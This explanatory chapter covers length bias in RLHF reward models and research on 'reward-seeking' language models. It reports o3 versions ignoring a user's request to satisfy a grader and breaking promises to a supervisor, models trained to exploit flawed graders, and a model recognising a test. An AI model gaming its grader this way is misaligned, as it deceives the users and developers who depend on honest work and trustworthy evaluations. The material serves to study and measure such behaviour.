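A copying network trains on correct copies, so a length pattern in its data never makes a training answer wrong. Chatbots also learn from judgements of their answers in a later stage of training, and those judgements can favour something other than quality.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A reward model then learns to give each answer a score, r, that predicts these choices. The usual formula is

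P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The probability that one answer is preferred to another is 50 per cent when their scores are equal, and a lead of one point raises it to 73 per cent. Next, the language model writes answers to many requests, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

If people usually prefer the longer answer, they may do so because it contains more useful information or because length itself impresses them. In both cases, a reward model predicts their choices better if it counts length in an answer's favour.

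Suppose a reward model gives 3 points for a correct answer and 1 point for every 100 words. Someone asks for the capital of Australia. One answer correctly says Canberra in 20 words and scores 3.2. Another says Sydney in 400 words and scores 4.0, so the reward model predicts a 69 per cent chance that people would prefer the wrong answer. When the correct answer is also the longer one, the reward model ranks it higher. The short correct answer and the long wrong one form a conflict input, like TRAINED for the copying network. A language model trained on these scores earns as many points for 300 extra words as for a correct answer, and the extra words are often easier to produce.

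### Why a reward model counts length

A reward model can learn to reward length even if the people comparing answers ignored it. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) demonstrates this in a simulation where a hidden factor, user engagement, affects both the quality of an answer and its length. The simulated preference is twice the quality plus random noise, so length has no effect on it. An ordinary reward model still gives length some weight, and padding an answer without changing its content raises its score.

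This can happen when the reward model sees quality only imperfectly. For a simplified calculation, suppose that quality and length each equal the hidden factor plus independent noise, and that the reward model sees quality with some further noise. If the factor and all three sources of noise have the same variance, the best linear prediction of people's preference is

1.2 × measured quality + 0.4 × length

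Length gets some weight because it is evidence about the hidden factor, and so about the part of quality that the reward model can't measure. With a perfect measure of quality, the weights would be 2 and 0. Similarly, a length pattern helps a copying network only while the network has learned the rule imperfectly. But a network can learn to detect the end of a string almost perfectly, whereas a reward model's measure of quality is always imperfect, so length can remain useful throughout the reward model's training.

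Length is good evidence of quality only if the answers come from the same source as those that people compared. Once a language model trains on the scores, it can make answers longer without making them better, and length then no longer indicates quality.

As a remedy, the simulation also estimates the effect of quality after subtracting whatever length predicts. This brought the weight on length close to zero. But the researchers knew that length had no effect on preference because they built the simulation that way. With real comparisons, some people may want a longer answer for its own sake.

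### Newer reward models can err the other way

*A Long Way to Go* (2023) investigated correlations with length in RLHF, and later papers cite it as one of the works that documented length bias.

Fein and colleagues found the opposite bias in the four newer reward models they tested. They cite evidence that methods for removing the old bias often overcorrect, which may explain the reversal.

This makes crude remedies risky. One standard method, which *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) uses for comparison, subtracts 0.001 points per character. At six characters per word, the 400-word answer about Sydney loses 2.4 points and the correct 20-word answer loses 0.1. The correct answer then wins by 3.1 to 1.6. But in a reward model that already scores long answers too low, the same penalty would make more long correct answers score below wrong ones.

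### Are length and quality separable inside a reward model?

A more careful method estimates how a particular reward model's scores change with length, then subtracts that change. It works for a bias in either direction, but it assumes the score is the sum of a fair score and a term that depends only on length. If good answers really are longer, the estimated length term will include some of their quality.

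*CoLD* (2025) tries to keep a step's length from affecting its score in reward models that score each step of a maths solution. It treats correctness and length as separate causes of the score, and models how the score would change if a step's length varied while its correctness stayed fixed. An added component learns to estimate the effect of length, and the method subtracts that estimate from the score.

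Other researchers change the activity of selected neurons in the reward model while it runs. *Debiasing Reward Models* does this to reduce five biases, including length bias. For each bias, the researchers considered seven neuron counts, from 50 to 5,000, and they searched all 16,807 combinations. Because they had to tune these counts, it remains unclear how many neurons the model uses to store any one bias.

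*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) instead trains a reward model to separate information that should determine the score from information that shouldn't. This made its scores much less sensitive to length than those of other reward models, which gave markedly lower scores to longer maths answers. But the comparison used the average score at each length, and longer answers may belong to harder problems, so a falling average could partly reflect difficulty.

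Fein and colleagues removed a length direction from reward models. Their experiment is better evidence about whether length and correctness can be separated, because it held correctness fixed. After the removal, most of the newer models picked the correct answer more often when it was long and about as often as before when it was short, so the information they use to tell correct answers from incorrect ones must lie largely outside that direction. The older DeBERTa had no hidden preference for correct answers that the removal could reveal.

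These tests concern maths, where an answer can get longer without becoming more or less correct. But if someone asks for a full explanation of a medical condition, a good answer needs more words than a bad one, so making the score independent of length would be a mistake. Fein and colleagues therefore aim only to stop a reward model from scoring a wrong answer above a correct one just because it is wordier.

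### When the grader and the developer want different things

The score in reinforcement learning can come from an automatic grader, such as one that runs tests on code, instead of a model of human preferences. A language model that knows enough about its own training could learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, whether or not the user or developer wants it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking.

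One example comes from a version of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, late in its reinforcement learning. A user asked for an odd number, but the prompt also contained a stray block of data showing that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model's written reasoning showed it disregarding the user to satisfy the grader. The researchers chose the example for its clarity, so it doesn't show how common the behaviour is.

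A reward-seeking model behaves differently from one that follows the developer's intentions only when the reward conflicts with those intentions. Stating the conflict in the prompt isn't a reliable way to separate them, because a capable model may recognise the test. GPT-5.5, for instance, treated one such prompt as a test and wrote the code that users preferred.

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs before running the tests. They generated thousands of artificial documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers, and trained two copies of the same model on opposite sets. For example, one set might describe a grader that rewards single quotation marks in code and users who prefer double ones, while the other set reverses the two. The documents described only what the grader rewarded and what users preferred, never how AI models behaved, so a model couldn't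 simply imitate an example.

The measure, which they call a contrastive gap, is the difference between the two copies:

gap = rate of single quotes when the grader wants them and users don't − rate when users want them and the grader doesn't

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preferences. The conflict is needed because a model that learns only about the grader's preferences may infer that users share them. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that an invented EU law required a certain coding style. It reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

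Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model. They had trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps always favoured the party that the version was trained to please. The version trained to please users was less consistent, with gaps that slightly favoured the grader on three other sets of tasks. Its gaps had still moved towards users compared with the original model, and the researchers think it hadn't learned its preference thoroughly.

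### Later versions of o3 sided more with the grader

The main experiment used four versions of o3 from one training run, which aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. Højmark and colleagues trained 36 copies of each version, one for each combination of three matters of coding style, the six pairings of four parties (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and the invented EU law) and the two directions of each conflict. They then gave the copies 14 sets of coding tasks.

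On average, the later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other parties. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the later versions hadn't just become better at following whatever the documents described. The increase was clearest on two of the four main task sets; it was smaller on the other two, where the evidence was mixed.

Coding style is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the test to measure honesty instead. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

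| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke promises about as often before reading the documents, so the 87 per cent figure doesn't show that they taught it to do so. The large change came from the documents indicating that the grader rewards honesty. In the early version, both sets of documents greatly reduced promise-breaking, possibly because both made honesty more prominent. The difference between the two columns is therefore more informative than either rate alone. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave the same pattern.

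Training that encourages cheating can also increase reward-seeking. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had separately trained models to exploit flaws in their graders. On one coding-style choice, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points for Redwood's version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, the gap was 15 points for Redwood's version and 2 for the original.

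Højmark and colleagues also cite evidence about the internal mechanism. Anthropic found that probes on Claude Fable 5 could distinguish environments that were easier to exploit from harder ones. When Anthropic steered the model against its representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its reward in training fell. The model therefore used that representation, but this doesn't show whether it would favour the grader over its developer.

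The o3 result may not apply to other training runs. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not replicate it in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo 3's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the method may have been less sensitive on that model. Højmark and colleagues note that even their own models seldom recalled the documents on some tasks.

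### How a trait spreads during training

The o3 experiments show a trait becoming stronger but not why. One simple account treats traits somewhat like genes in a population, which become more common when they help their carriers reproduce. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies this idea to GRPO, a method in which a model makes several attempts at each task and learns from how their rewards compare. A trait's weight changes with each batch of attempts by

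Δθ = κη × π × Ā

Here π is the share of attempts that show the trait, Ā is their average advantage (how far their rewards are above the group average, in standard deviations), and κη is a constant that depends on the training setup.

If the rewards for attempts with the trait are g standard deviations above those for the rest, Ā equals g(1 − π), because a common trait raises the average it is compared with. The change in weight is then proportional to g × π × (1 − π). For the same g, a trait found in half of the attempts gains weight about 25 times as fast as one found in 1 per cent. A trait that never appears gains no weight, however much reward it would bring. The Beam report found that starting frequency and reward advantage together predicted changes in behaviour better than starting frequency alone did.

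Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a more formal framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the paper tests it on several reinforcement learning set-ups. The framework predicts that for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

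Suppose, for example, that a developer can run 10,000 training attempts. If all of them use one environment, the model gets 10,000 chances to learn tricks that work only there. If they are spread evenly over 100 environments, it gets 100 chances to learn the tricks for each. But if working out what the grader rewards helps in every environment, all 10,000 attempts can still strengthen that habit.

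*Physics of RL* explores the same idea in a mathematical toy model. In each environment, the expected reward is

p × S + (1 − p) × K

where p is the chance that the model reasons about reward, S is its expected reward when it does, and K is its expected reward when it relies on skills specific to that environment. If S is initially larger than K, and reasoning about reward transfers well while the specific skills hardly transfer at all, enough variety makes reward-seeking win. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety it needs. On logarithmic scales the boundary is nearly a straight line, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the required variety by about the same factor.

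Reading instructions carefully and doing what the user asks can also help in every environment, so training on varied environments favours them too. If the grader is always accurate, reward-seeking has no advantage over following the user's intentions unless it is easier to learn or already more common. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is plausible partly because it is a simple goal that requires no extra reasoning about how to achieve some other end. But the same argument makes a range of related goals plausible, not only reward-seeking.

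### How far the comparison with length patterns goes

Reward-seeking and a length pattern in copying pose the same problem for testing, because each shows only when it conflicts with the intended behaviour. The unwanted tendency can also be stronger on some sets of conflict inputs than on others, as it was across the coding tasks.

But reward-seeking is less fixed than a length pattern. A copying network that stops at 40 letters has learned something specific to that length, whereas the late version of o3 kept or broke its promises depending on its estimate of the grader's preferences. Reward-seeking is closer to an algorithm that takes those preferences as an input, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku takes the line width from the text instead of storing one limit. There may therefore be no particular output habit to remove.

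This also makes it harder to correct with more data. If a developer adds 45-letter strings to the copying data, a network that stops at 40 makes errors, and training weakens the habit. If the developer instead corrects a grader that rewards dishonesty on some task, a reward-seeking model that notices the correction will be honest on that task and receive full reward. Højmark and colleagues therefore argue that adding more kinds of training tasks may not remove reward-seeking. A wider range of reinforcement learning tasks could make attention to the grader more useful, whereas more varied string lengths make a copying network's letter count less useful for predicting EOS.

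Training also exerts a different pressure when the grader is wrong. In a copying task, a length pattern stops reducing the loss once the network has learned the rule perfectly. But when the grader rewards something the developer didn't intend, a model that follows the developer's intentions loses reward every time, so training keeps pushing it away from the intended behaviour.

Length bias in a reward model has features of both. It begins as a regularity in people's choices, and researchers can test for it with pairs of answers in which length and correctness conflict. Once the reward model has learned the bias, however, length becomes part of the reward. A language model can then learn to write long answers because they score well, without representing a grader at all. To find out whether it has become a reward-seeker, researchers would have to change its beliefs about which answers the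 grader scores highly and see whether its answers become shorter.
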